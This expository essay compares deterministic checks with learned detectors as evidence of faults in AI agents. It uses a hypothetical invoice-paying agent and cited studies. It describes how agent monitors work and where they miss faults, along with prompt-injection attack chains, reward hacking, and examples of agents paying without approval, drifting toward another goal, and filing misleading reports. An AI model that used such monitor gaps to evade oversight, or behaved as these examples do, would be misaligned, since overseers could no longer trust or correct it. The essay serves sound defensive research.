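# Standards of evidence for faults in AI agents: deterministic checks and learned detectors

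## What a fault is and how an agent's behaviour is recorded and tested

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment service, and reading their results. People usually rely on a record of an agent's actions to establish that it did something wrong, but they disagree about what kind of evidence is good enough. One approach is the deterministic check, a program that applies a precisely written requirement to the record and always gives the same verdict on the same record. The other is the learned detector, which bases its verdict on parameters fitted to data and typically scores how unusual or suspicious the behaviour looks.

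### A run, its trace and its end state

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A clerk asks it in writing to pay this week's invoices and report the total. The agent calls a tool that opens the first invoice and returns its text, which includes a supplier's name and an amount of €1,200. The agent looks the supplier up in the company's register and gets back a bank account number. It asks a manager for approval, reads the reply, calls the payment tool and receives a confirmation. It repeats this for invoices of €850 and €430, then reports that it has paid three invoices totalling €2,480.

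The trace of this run is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is the condition of files, databases and accounts after the run, which here includes three new transfers in the bank ledger. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The trace may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the end state depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

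An end state records the results of an agent's actions but not the steps that led to them. The ledger alone doesn't show whether the agent consulted the register or copied an account number from somewhere else. A trace records those steps, but its only evidence of the results is what the payment tool returned, and a tool can fail without reporting an error.

Some benchmarks grade only the end state. τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, passes a run if it finishes in a state equivalent to a target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that many different sequences of actions can correctly lead to that state. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examine a run from τ-Bench's successor that shows what this kind of grading can miss. An airline customer with seven reservations asks an agent to find the ones that clash and cancel the duplicates. The agent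 cancels the right two, leaving the database in the correct state, and the run gets full marks. But the trace shows that the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade, and that it never re-read the reservations to confirm the cancellations. The second complaint is weaker because the requirement to re-read came from a plan that a language model wrote for the evaluation.

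Traces can also contain evidence that nobody used during the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trace before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief or action, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the traces, and the study has no figures for agreement between human readers, so the percentages may not be exact.

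### Five ways for the invoice agent to go wrong

- **Wrong total.** The agent makes all three payments correctly and reports €2,840, having swapped two digits.
- **Payment without approval.** It pays the €850 invoice before the manager has answered. The manager approves ten minutes later.
- **Payee from an email.** An email that came with the €1,200 invoice gives a new account number, and the agent pays into that account without consulting the register.
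- **Slow drift.** The agent starts out paying promptly. Over a run of several hundred invoices it works more and more towards another goal, keeping the company's cash balance high: it queries trivial details and holds payments for one more day. Each query is defensible taken alone.
- **Misleading report.** The agent never submits the €430 invoice for approval. It then reports: "I paid every approved invoice, €2,050 in total." That is literally true, and the clerk concludes that nothing is outstanding.

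All five are faults, because in each the agent departed from what it had to do, and such a departure is a fault whether or not anyone notices harm. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) glossary *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault similarly, as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of a system from the "acceptable / usual / standard condition". However, it treats these three adjectives as interchangeable, and an agent's usual behaviour can be unacceptable.

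Computer scientists often use "fault" for something further back in the causal chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. Under these definitions, the invoice agent's tendency to trust emails would be the fault, the wrong account number in its working notes would be the error, and the arrival of €1,200 in a stranger's account would be the failure.

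Whichever usage one adopts, it is useful to reserve "failure" for a result that falls short of what the user should get. The €850 payment that went out ten minutes before the manager approved it is a fault without a failure, because the company owed the supplier the money and the manager was willing to release it. If the manager had refused, the same fault would have led to a failure.

Requirements can be defective as well. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a trace or an end state meets it. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Anthropic reports the reverse case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking evaluation as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer.

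An anomaly, as distinct from a fault, is behaviour that is unusual compared with earlier runs. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines it as an observation in a region where P⁺, the probability distribution of normal behaviour in a given setting, is low. P⁺ is unknown, so a detector estimates it from past runs and gives each new run an anomaly score, which measures how far the run departs from what the estimate predicts.

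Faults and anomalies only partly overlap. If the invoice agent has copied account numbers out of emails since its first day, then copying them is normal, and a detector fitted to those runs will give the fault a low anomaly score. If a supplier then sends an invoice in Portuguese for the first time, the agent might call a translation tool it has never used before and do everything else correctly, which would make the run a clear anomaly but a harmless one.

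Harmless anomalies can be common. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), monitors of agent behaviour raised alarms on 36% of healthy episodes, even with a baseline matched to the setting that controls the randomness of the model's output. The paper does not treat detections at that false-alarm rate as usable evidence.

Papers also vary in how they use the word "anomaly". *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to anything that interrupts a task or keeps an agent from completing it effectively. This definition makes "anomaly" nearly a synonym of "failure" and excludes the Portuguese invoice.

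### Checks and detectors

A deterministic check for the invoice agent might search the trace for an earlier approval of each invoice it paid. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a working check for sums of money, which requires every figure the agent asserts to appear in a tool result it received or follow from such results by arithmetic. This check raised no false alarms on 25 healthy episodes and caught an inserted figure at the step where it appeared. It should catch the €2,840, but it would not flag the misleading report, because €2,050 is the correct sum of two real payments. *GroundEval* (2026) applies deterministic checks to less arithmetical questions, including access control and whether the agent could see the relevant evidence.

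Learned detectors include anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary runs look like, and trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of good and bad runs. They also include LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether another model's behaviour was acceptable. An LLM judge counts as a learned detector because its parameters come from training. Unlike an anomaly detector, it assesses a run against the instructions in its prompt and needs no history of normal runs. A judge given the company's payment rules could flag the email habit in the first trace it processed.

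*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares a trained classifier with LLM judges at finding false successes, which are runs where the agent reports success but the task failed. Their scores correlated at only 0.41, and each method caught cases the other missed.

A learned detector can give repeatable results. The classifier in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* is a collection of decision trees that scores a run in about a millisecond, and with its parameters fixed, the same software should give the same input the same score every time. An LLM judge may return different verdicts on the same trace, and Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders. But even a repeatable score doesn't come with a stated requirement that a reader could compare with the trace, so rerunning the classifier doesn't show which rule the agent broke, if it broke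 one.

### Four properties of evidence

That example separates two properties that people often run together under the word "evidence", and there are two more.

Evidence is repeatable if another person who applies the same procedure to the same record gets the same verdict. It is inspectable if that person can see which requirement and which parts of the record led to the verdict. The parts attached for this purpose are called a receipt. Evidence is correct if the verdict matches what the agent did. It is complete if neither the record nor the procedure omits anything relevant to the question.

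An experiment in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) shows that a deterministic check can give the same result every time, using rules anyone can read, and still miss defects. The researchers took six sound dossiers of evidence about computer networks and made four altered versions of each. Each version had one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. All 24 passed the system's deterministic gate because none of its rules covered these defects. Two LLM verifiers then assessed every dossier three times and also accepted all 24. The researchers had also written a checker for the four planted defects, but they acknowledge that it recognises only those four.

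A record can be incomplete even when the procedure is sound. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes what repeated from what information supported an output, and establishing the second requires evidence preserved from the time of the run. If the invoice agent's trace omits the register's reply, a lookup next month may return a different account number, and repeating the lookup will not recover the number the agent saw. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that "replay" can mean either running a live model again or reconstructing a run from its stored record, so the word alone does not specify what was repeated.

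The LLM judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) can look up the recorded steps and the final screen, but by design it cannot see the agent's reasoning or the code the agent ran.

### What the evidence is for

Different decisions require different amounts of each property. Deciding whether to investigate requires the least, because a false lead wastes some of a reviewer's time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends its classifier only as a triage signal for this decision, because half of the runs the classifier flagged at the chosen setting were false alarms.

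Stopping an action is harder because the evidence must be available before the payment tool runs, when the trace is still incomplete. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that flag anomalies and either halt the agent or call in a human, and it classes financial transactions as irreversible. Halting a valid payment by mistake makes a supplier wait a day, but failing to halt a faulty one may lose the money permanently.

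In training, a verdict becomes a reward or penalty for the model. A mistake in the verdict then affects a great many runs, and the model may learn to get a favourable verdict instead of meeting the requirement behind it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Assigning responsibility for a failure requires evidence of what caused it, as well as evidence that the run failed. Wang and colleagues, studying cooperating agents, found 25 failed runs in one benchmark in which a content filter at the model provider had crashed the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of these runs, the benchmark's labels wrongly attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator.

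### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that reviewers have read 1,000 runs of the invoice agent and found one fault in each of 100 of them, and that a set of deterministic checks has flagged some of the 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a fault | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Runs without a fault | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty runs that are flagged, 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free runs that are flagged, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Deterministic checks can also raise false alarms. For example, a check that requires the word "approved" will flag a run in which the manager wrote "fine, go ahead". How much to trust a single flag also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are faulty, which is 10% in this table.

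Coverage is the share of the faults that matter that a set of checks can detect. Suppose 80 of the 100 faults are wrong totals, missing approvals and payees taken from emails, and the other 20 are drift and misleading reports, for which the set has no check. Coverage is then 80%, even though the checks found only 72 of the 80 and missed eight, perhaps because the trace did not record when the approval came. The figure also depends on a judgement about which faults matter and how much. If we count by kind of fault, the same checks cover three of the five kinds, and weighting by the money at stake would give another figure.

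A detector with a good overall detection rate can still miss every fault of one type. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults that the researchers had planted in runs of medical agents, but it accepted all 38 runs in which they had removed a required laboratory check.

Outside such experiments, the top row of the table is mostly guesswork because undetected faults can't be counted. Researchers therefore plant faults. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs each of 637 faulty variants with a clean control from the same episode and scores a verifier by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which would be 67 percentage points for the table above. Natural faults can take a long time to appear. A replication in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* found only two candidate fabrications in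 55 episodes, too few to support any claim about detection. However, experimenters choose the mix of planted faults, so a detection rate measured on them applies to a working agent only to the extent that the agent's own faults resemble them.

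## The view that only a repeatable check establishes a fault

On one view, only a written rule and a trace that shows the agent breaking it can prove a fault, while an anomaly score is a reason to look for one. Suppose the company bought its invoice agent from a vendor and wants compensation for the €1,200 that the agent paid to an account number from an email. The vendor denies that the agent did anything wrong. On this view, a high anomaly score for the run wouldn't prove the company's case. The company would need to produce the rule that every account number must come from the register, along with a trace in which the agent paid the invoice without opening the register.

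The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. A finding of fault must be open to testing by someone who distrusts the person who made it.
2. A repeatable check with a stated rule lets that person test the finding.
3. A score lets that person recompute the score and nothing more.
4. A score may therefore prompt an inquiry, but it cannot establish a fault.

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons in *AgentTriage*, which describes a system for diagnosing security incidents in agent runs. They ask which conclusions a third party could replay from the record, and hold that a conclusion nobody can recompute is "not auditable, however accurate it happens to be". A diagnosis that rests on a model's judgement fails this test because checking it means running the model again. They do not conclude that such a diagnosis fails to establish a fault, which would require a stronger claim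 about what a finding is for.

### Why a finding should survive distrust

The vendor wants its agent cleared, the company wants its money, and whoever ran the detector may also have sold it. If accepting a finding depends on trusting whoever made it, each side can present a finding from someone it trusts, and the dispute remains unresolved.

One objection is that people rightly act on evidence they can't test. For example, a company can hold back a suspicious payment for a day without proof that would satisfy the vendor. Holders of the view can agree, because their premise is about asserting that the agent broke a rule, and holding back a payment doesn't assert that.

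Expert judgement is a harder case for this view. Hospitals accept a radiologist's reading of a scan, though no program reproduces it. A second radiologist can look at the same scan and dispute the first one's reasons, so a finding can be open to challenge without being repeatable. Two careful readers of the invoice agent's misleading report could likewise look at the same trace and argue about whether the report would deceive a clerk. Requiring findings to be testable therefore doesn't by itself show that only a repeatable check establishes a fault. Holders of the view must also claim that such arguments between readers don't count as tests. Their best reason is that readers may never agree, whereas people can settle a rule before the agent runs. AgentTriage fixes its policy before the run, which prevents anyone from adjusting the rule to suit the result.

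### Four checks on the invoice agent

The first check for the invoice agent might be a program that adds the amounts in the three payment confirmations and compares the sum with the total in the agent's report. If they differ, the evidence of the fault is the three confirmations and the sentence that states the total. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* includes a check of this sort, which recomputes the total from the tool results that the run received. It needs no baseline of normal runs, no threshold and no calibration.

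Another check compares each run with a list of required calls, which for each invoice might be a register lookup, an approval request and a payment. It would show that the run with the emailed account number lacks the lookup for the €1,200 invoice, and that the run with the misleading report lacks the approval request for the €430 invoice. It wouldn't show whether the agent's wording concealed the missing request. The list should contain only the calls that the company's rules require. As *Replayable Financial Agents* points out, several paths may be reasonable for the same case, so a departure from the usual sequence isn't a fault in itself.

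A program that looks for required calls also has to distinguish a call from its effect. AgentTriage records tool requests and tool results as separate events and links a request to a result only if both carry the same call identifier. In one of its test cases, an agent followed an untrusted instruction to write a file to a protected location. The request proved that the agent had attempted the write, and the matching result proved that it had succeeded.

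Checks can also cover what tools return. The register always replies with a supplier's name and an account number in a fixed format, so half a record or a paragraph of instructions can't be a genuine reply. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a check on the shape of tool results raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy episodes and caught 46% of the cases where the experiment had corrupted what the agent read. A wrong account number in the right format would pass, and only a comparison with an outside source would reveal it. An alarm from this check is better evidence about the tool than about the agent. The agent commits a fault only if it acts on the corrupt reply when it should not.

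### A rule about what came first

The €850 payment raises a different problem. The trace contains both the payment and the manager's approval, and the fault lies in their order. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, express requirements of this kind in first-order temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens at different points in a sequence of events. Their rule that every destructive action was approved earlier looks like this:

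□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

- □ means "at every point in the trace".
- ∀a means "for every a", where a stands for whatever the agent acts on.
- destructive(a) is true at a point where the agent deletes, cancels or purges a.
- → means "if the left side is true, then so is the right side".
- ◆ means "now or at some earlier point".
- approved(a) is true at a point where the trace records an approval for a.

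The logic is first-order because the variable a lets a rule refer to particular items of data, and temporal because □ and ◆ range over points in time. A monitor, which is a program that checks the trace against the formula, searches for the opposite of the rule:

destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Any point where this expression is true is a violation. For the invoice agent, pays(a) replaces destructive(a). When the agent pays the €850 invoice, the trace contains no earlier approval for it, so the monitor raises an alarm. The approval that arrives ten minutes later doesn't affect this result, because ◆ doesn't cover the future.

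Kekatos and colleagues applied rules of this form to STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which each call looks harmless and the last one does the damage. In chain 395, the agent called search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. Their software discarded the two calls that only read data and turned the others into two events, an approval at point 309 of the log and a destructive action at point 310. Nothing destructive happens at point 309, so the rule holds trivially. At point 310, the destructive action makes the left side of the formula true and the approval one point earlier makes the right side true, so the rule holds again and the monitor raises no alarm.

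Chain 0 produces a single event, in which the agent exports data. The rule for exports is the same as the rule for destructive actions, with export(a) in place of destructive(a). The log contains no approval for this chain, so ¬◆ approved(a) is true and the monitor raises an alarm.

Anyone can rerun these two verdicts, but on chain 395 the monitor missed a harmful deletion, since STAC contains only attacks. The "approval" was the agent's own call to a tool with "confirm" in its name. Kekatos and colleagues count a call as an approval if the tool's name includes a word such as "confirm", "approve" or "verify", and nothing in the example shows that a person agreed to anything. On STAC they also replaced *a* with the number of the chain, so one approval covers every later action in the same chain. With that change, the manager's approval of the €1,200 invoice would have excused the unapproved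 payment of €850.

### What a sceptic can test

Anyone who reads the rule and the four calls can see the weaknesses in the verdict on chain 395, and holders of the view would count that as an advantage. A sceptic can also repeat the check with different software. Kekatos and colleagues ran their STAC rules through four programs: their own, the existing monitor MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a mathematically verified core, and DejaVu, which other researchers developed and which uses a different procedure. All four flagged the same 347 chains. Kekatos and colleagues point out that agreement between programs that read the same log tests the implementation but not the specification.

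People have to check the specification by reading it. When Kekatos and colleagues validated theirs, they found that the pattern "ack", meant to match acknowledgements, also matched the names of unrelated tools for Slack. They corrected the pattern and published the figures from before and after.

*GroundEval*, which tests whether agents obtained their evidence properly, states three properties that a sceptic can rely on. The first is independence from a judge, meaning that scores for the agent's answers depend on an event log, a set of documents and an access policy, not on another model's opinion. The second is determinism given the trace, meaning that the same trace under the same configuration always gets the same score for the agent's steps. If the score changes between two versions of an agent, the evaluator can't be the cause. The third is bounded scope, meaning that GroundEval covers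 only failures in how the agent reached its answer, such as opening a forbidden document or declaring that something doesn't exist without searching for it, and not subjective qualities such as style and persuasiveness.

In one GroundEval test, the agent had to find out whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared in the company's Confluence wiki on a certain day. It answered that no such page existed. The page did exist, but the trace shows that the agent never opened it. GroundEval gave the answer 0 and the whole run 0.19. Two LLM judges, who received only the question and the agent's prose, gave it 0.90 and 0.85, and one credited it with checking "all Confluence activity on that date". This is good evidence against grading an agent on its own account of what it did, but a judge with access to the trace might have noticed that the agent never opened the page.

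Another GroundEval case shows why it helps to have the rule in writing. An agent was asked whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. It said yes, partly because Patty had once attended a meeting with both of them. GroundEval marked this wrong because the discussion was in meeting transcripts that her role did not allow her to open. Some readers may find this definition of what a person could have known too narrow, since people also hear about things in casual conversation. Because the rule is written down, they can see exactly which part of the verdict to reject.

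A sceptic is much less able to check what the record leaves out. Ying and colleagues require four things of a replayable diagnosis: a closed set of inputs, a computation that those inputs fully determine, claims that cite recorded events, and an explicit refusal to conclude when necessary evidence is missing. They say that a diagnosis can meet all four and still be wrong about what happened, because the computation can't include an event that the software never recorded. On 120 cases that reviewers had independently adjudicated, AgentTriage's diagnosis was right in every required respect and supported by the evidence 86% of the time, and rerunning the other cases would have produced the same diagnoses.

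Defective tools cause similar problems. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) traces known defects in benchmark tools to the verdicts that depend on them. If a tool fails to write a value that the benchmark's evaluator later reads, the evaluator may consistently reach a different verdict than it would with a working tool.

Missing records matter more for some rules than for others. ARATest, a program by He, Liu and Chen (2026), checks the claims of research papers against the underlying evidence. *From Prose to Properties* proves that a single failing case refutes a claim that is supposed to hold in every case, however many cases are added, while a later failure can still overturn a pass. This suits a view about how to establish faults, but it requires that each case can be decided from its own evidence. The approval rule doesn't meet that requirement, because it raises an alarm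 when the log shows no earlier approval, and a recovered log file containing the manager's approval would overturn that alarm.

Passing a set of checks does not establish that a run was free of faults. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a 49-step run in which the agent broke none of the audited rules, made no claim that could be false, and never fixed the problem it was assigned. Only the test of the task's outcome marked the run as a failure.

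People who hold this view can reply that the checks can be tested too. For *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) wrote a program that reads the final databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages, and looks for seven kinds of failure. One occurs when a tool returns an error that doesn't show whether the action went through, and the agent tries again without checking, which could mean paying a supplier twice. The program correctly classified all 21 control runs that the researchers had constructed with known verdicts. That is a useful test of whether the program works as intended, though 21 runs are few for seven kinds of failure.

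### What recomputing a score leaves open

An anomaly score can be as repeatable as a sum of three payments. The main monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* predicts measurements of each step from the steps before it, including the content of the agent's output, the model's certainty about its words, and details of the tool calls. The monitor compares its prediction error with the normal error in healthy runs, adds up any persistent excess, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from other healthy runs. The vendor could reproduce the alarm exactly from the trace, the parameters and the threshold.

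The vendor could then accept the number and still deny the fault, because the score does not identify a requirement that the agent broke. The baseline may also be the wrong one. When the monitor was trained on runs of one language model and applied to another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy episodes, all of them reproducible. Recalibrating it on the new model restored its ability to rank failed runs above healthy ones.

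Defenders of scores might instead suggest testing the detector on many runs whose faults are already known and counting its mistakes. Those who require a repeatable check answer that this tests the detector, whereas the dispute is about one payment. That answer isn't decisive, because a check with an imperfect rule has an error rate too, and Lia and Dipta tested theirs on known runs the same way. But the vendor can contest a check by producing the missing approval or showing that a pattern matched the wrong tool, while against a score it can only argue about averages. Someone also has to decide which of the known runs were faulty before anyone can measure an error rate, and that decision can't rest on the score.

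The third premise fits LLM judges badly, because they can give reasons. Suppose a judge writes that the agent paid the €850 invoice at step 14 and that the approval arrived at step 19. The vendor can look up both steps without running the judge again, so it is false that learned detectors yield only a score. People who hold this view can concede the point and keep most of their position. They would say that comparing the two steps with the rule establishes the fault, and that the judge only suggested where to look. How much the concession weakens their position depends on how often that comparison confirms the judge's reasons.

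### Checkers and judges on the same evidence

He and colleagues designed ARATest to check research in which AI agents run the experiments and report the findings. A typical check is simple. The paper on a training method called APT states that the method is 8.4 times faster than an alternative, but the training times in its own table are 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. No rounding of those figures gives 8.4. The APT team confirmed the error.

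For their main comparison, He and colleagues took results from two machine-learning papers and seeded 553 faults in the tables. Some faults swapped two cells, and others changed a value just enough to reverse a comparison the paper claimed. ARATest's checker, an LLM judge, and the same judge with access to an exact calculator then received identical packets of evidence. Each packet contained the claim in plain language, a structured version of it, and the numbers.

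| | Checker | LLM judge | LLM judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults detected | 553 of 553 | 342 of 553 | 319 of 553 |
| Packets with the correct verdict | 504 of 504 | 458 of 504 | 385 of 504 |
| Cited comparisons that were valid evidence | 1,434 of 1,434 | 565 of 833 | 464 of 579 |
| Packets with the same verdict in five attempts | ran once | 396 of 504 | 259 of 504 |
| False alarms on sound packets | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

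About a third of the comparisons that the plain judge cited were not valid evidence of a violation. Some of the errors were trivial, such as a difference with the right size but the wrong sign, when the prompt had not defined the sign. Still, anyone who treated the judge's reasons as proof without checking them would often have been wrong.

A method got credit for detecting a fault only if it cited a comparison that the fault had affected. In 127 of its 211 misses, the plain judge correctly rejected the claim because of a different failing comparison, so it noticed that something was wrong more often than the detection figure of 342 suggests. The number of correct verdicts, however, overstates how well the judges did. Because 485 of the 504 packets contained a violation, rejecting every packet unread would have produced more correct verdicts than either judge. The last column is weak evidence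 against calculators, because the judge called the calculator on only 44 packets, and on 37 of those the exchange then exceeded the experiment's input limit.

In the network-operations study *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, two LLM verifiers accepted all 24 altered dossiers and never changed their verdicts when they assessed the same dossier again. These verdicts were repeatable but wrong, so a check's authority can't come from repeatability alone. A rule-based checker, which the researchers had fixed in advance and hidden from the verifiers, rejected all 24 altered dossiers and accepted the six sound ones.

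A related experiment in the same study used 27 dossiers in which every observation looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to another record or was out of date. A method that judged only the visible content accepted all 27, while rules about source and date rejected them all.

Both studies, however, tested rules on faults that rules can express. ARATest's seeded faults reversed numerical comparisons, and the researchers kept an altered table only if a program had confirmed that the claim's truth value had flipped. A correct checker could hardly have missed these faults. The perfect score also depends on someone translating the claim faithfully into a rule. Across 33 existing research records, an agent did this, with all the necessary evidence attached, for only 54 of 243 claims. The network study's successful checker covered only the four defects that the researchers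 had planted. Neither study included anything like the invoice agent's slow drift or its misleading report.

Even for numerical faults, the result depended on the choice of tolerance. ARATest treats two numbers as too close to compare if they differ by less than half a unit in the last printed digit. In a test on 24 of the altered tables, doubling that margin hid 12 of the faults, and after doubling it again, the checker detected only the six in which cells had been swapped. He and colleagues set the tolerance before they created the faults, and others can inspect it, but a careless choice would have produced a checker that gave repeatable results while missing most of the faults.

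Defenders of this view can answer that they only claim to say what establishes a fault, and never promised to find every one. They can also point to errors that nobody planted. ARATest found eight claims that contradicted their recorded evidence, and the papers' authors confirmed a numerical mistake in two of them. But four of the eight contradictions came from converting papers into structured records, including one where the software had swapped two column headings. All eight could still be replayed, since replay, as He and colleagues put it, "checks only the step from evidence to verdict". Accusing an author of a fault because of the swapped headings would have been wrong.

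The network study concludes only that rules should handle known and precisely defined defects, which is a narrower claim than the view requires. Lia and Dipta found much better agreement between rules and judges: two LLM judges that read whole runs matched their program's flags in at least 95% of the comparisons. However, high agreement is easy to reach if most runs lack most kinds of failure, and these were again failures that a program could define. According to the network study, testing whether an LLM's interpretation adds anything would require independently labelled observations of an unfamiliar kind, for which nobody already has an exact check.

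## The view that learned detectors are indispensable

A deterministic check can only find violations of requirements that someone has written down. The company that runs the invoice agent wrote its rules before it had seen most of what the agent would do, and people who think learned detectors are indispensable doubt that the rules will ever cover every fault. Many requirements stay unwritten because people only notice that they have them when an agent does something they dislike. And some faults consist of steps that the rules permit individually, as when the drifting invoice agent queries one trivial detail at a time.

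These reasons show that any set of checks will miss some faults. For learned detectors to be indispensable, they must also find a useful share of those faults, and only experiments can show whether they do.

Robert Hommes, founder of Moyai, defends this view in The Next Web's *AI agent reliability requires a new model of observability*. He calls writing a new rule after each failure "whack-a-mole" and recommends looking first for behaviour that is different, then asking whether it is wrong. Hommes is a vendor with a commercial interest in this view, and his main example doesn't fit his recommendation well. In it, a purchasing agent consistently orders the wrong type of coffee bean while every request to the purchasing system succeeds. If the agent has ordered the wrong beans since its first day, the orders look normal and an anomaly detector would have no change to flag. A program that compares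 each order with the instruction would catch the first wrong order.

### Learning from healthy runs alone

Some detectors are given only safe examples and need no examples of faults. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes their task, known as one-class anomaly detection, as scoring a new input by how typical it is of the safe examples. Nobody has to list the kinds of harm, because unsafe behaviour of any kind should stand out, but this works only if faults are untypical of the safe examples.

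The main monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* is of this type. Its author, Sunny Dubey, describes each step with at least 43 numbers for content, certainty and actions. In full, the monitor works as follows:

1. It predicts the numbers for the next step from the steps so far. Dubey fits the predictor to healthy runs only.
2. It compares the prediction with what happened and divides each error by the error that is typical of healthy runs. It squares the results, keeps the largest and rescales it against healthy runs, which gives a surprise score z_t for step t. An ordinary step scores around 0.
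3. It accumulates the surprise in a running sum, S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), which starts at 0. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Because the sum can't fall below 0, a long quiet stretch doesn't build up credit that would hide a later problem.
4. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Dubey takes a separate group of healthy runs, records the highest sum that each one reaches, and picks a value that only a chosen share of them exceed, such as 5%.

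Suppose the invoice agent starts opening every invoice twice, and this makes each step mildly surprising, with z = 0.9. If k = 0.5, the sum grows by 0.4 at every step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum S | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at step 8. A monitor that waited for a single step with a surprise above 3 would not have raised an alarm. But if every step has a surprise of 0.4, which is less than k, the sum stays at 0 and the alarm never comes, however long the run lasts.

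The running sum is called a CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. Dubey keeps separate sums for content, certainty and actions and uses the largest, because averaging them would dilute a change that affects only one. The predictor is a network with fixed random connections, so only its output layer needs fitting. Fitting it takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

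Accumulation helps most when the run continues for many steps after the fault begins. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that has no memory, using 1,002 runs with injected faults. The monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the simpler one's when at least nine steps remained after the fault, but only nine points higher when three or fewer remained.

### What Dubey's monitor caught

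Dubey collected 2,823 runs, mostly from models with three to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For each fault that Dubey injected, the table gives the share of faulty runs that the monitor detected. Each range covers the datasets that contained the fault.

| Injected fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Chain of tool errors | 17–100% |
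| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed data in a tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting changes in what an agent does than changes in what it reads or writes. The same pattern appeared in ATBench, a collection of runs that other researchers had labelled, where the monitor flagged 51% of the runs with over-privileged actions and 4% of those with inaccurate information. Dubey added measurements of tool results, such as how closely a result relates to the query, which raised the detection rate for corrupted content from 28% to 59%. The monitor still could not detect a wrong number in the right format, such as a false account number in the invoice agent's case.

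A bigger problem is that the monitor fails on a model it was not calibrated for, which affects its ranking of runs as well as its false alarms. Ranking is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fault-free run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs of Qwen 2.5 and applied it to runs of Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, with matching tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, and recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised it to 0.885.

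A company that gives its agent a new model has no working monitor until it has collected enough healthy runs of that model. Someone also has to establish, without the monitor, that those runs are healthy.

The monitor did worst on faults that nobody had injected. Dubey ran an agent 30 times with a setting that made its output more random, and 11 runs failed on their own. The agent stopped without finishing in seven of them, invented a count in three, and combined retrieved material in a way its sources did not support in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to rank failed runs as healthier than successful ones. A five-line program that checks for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven unfinished runs.

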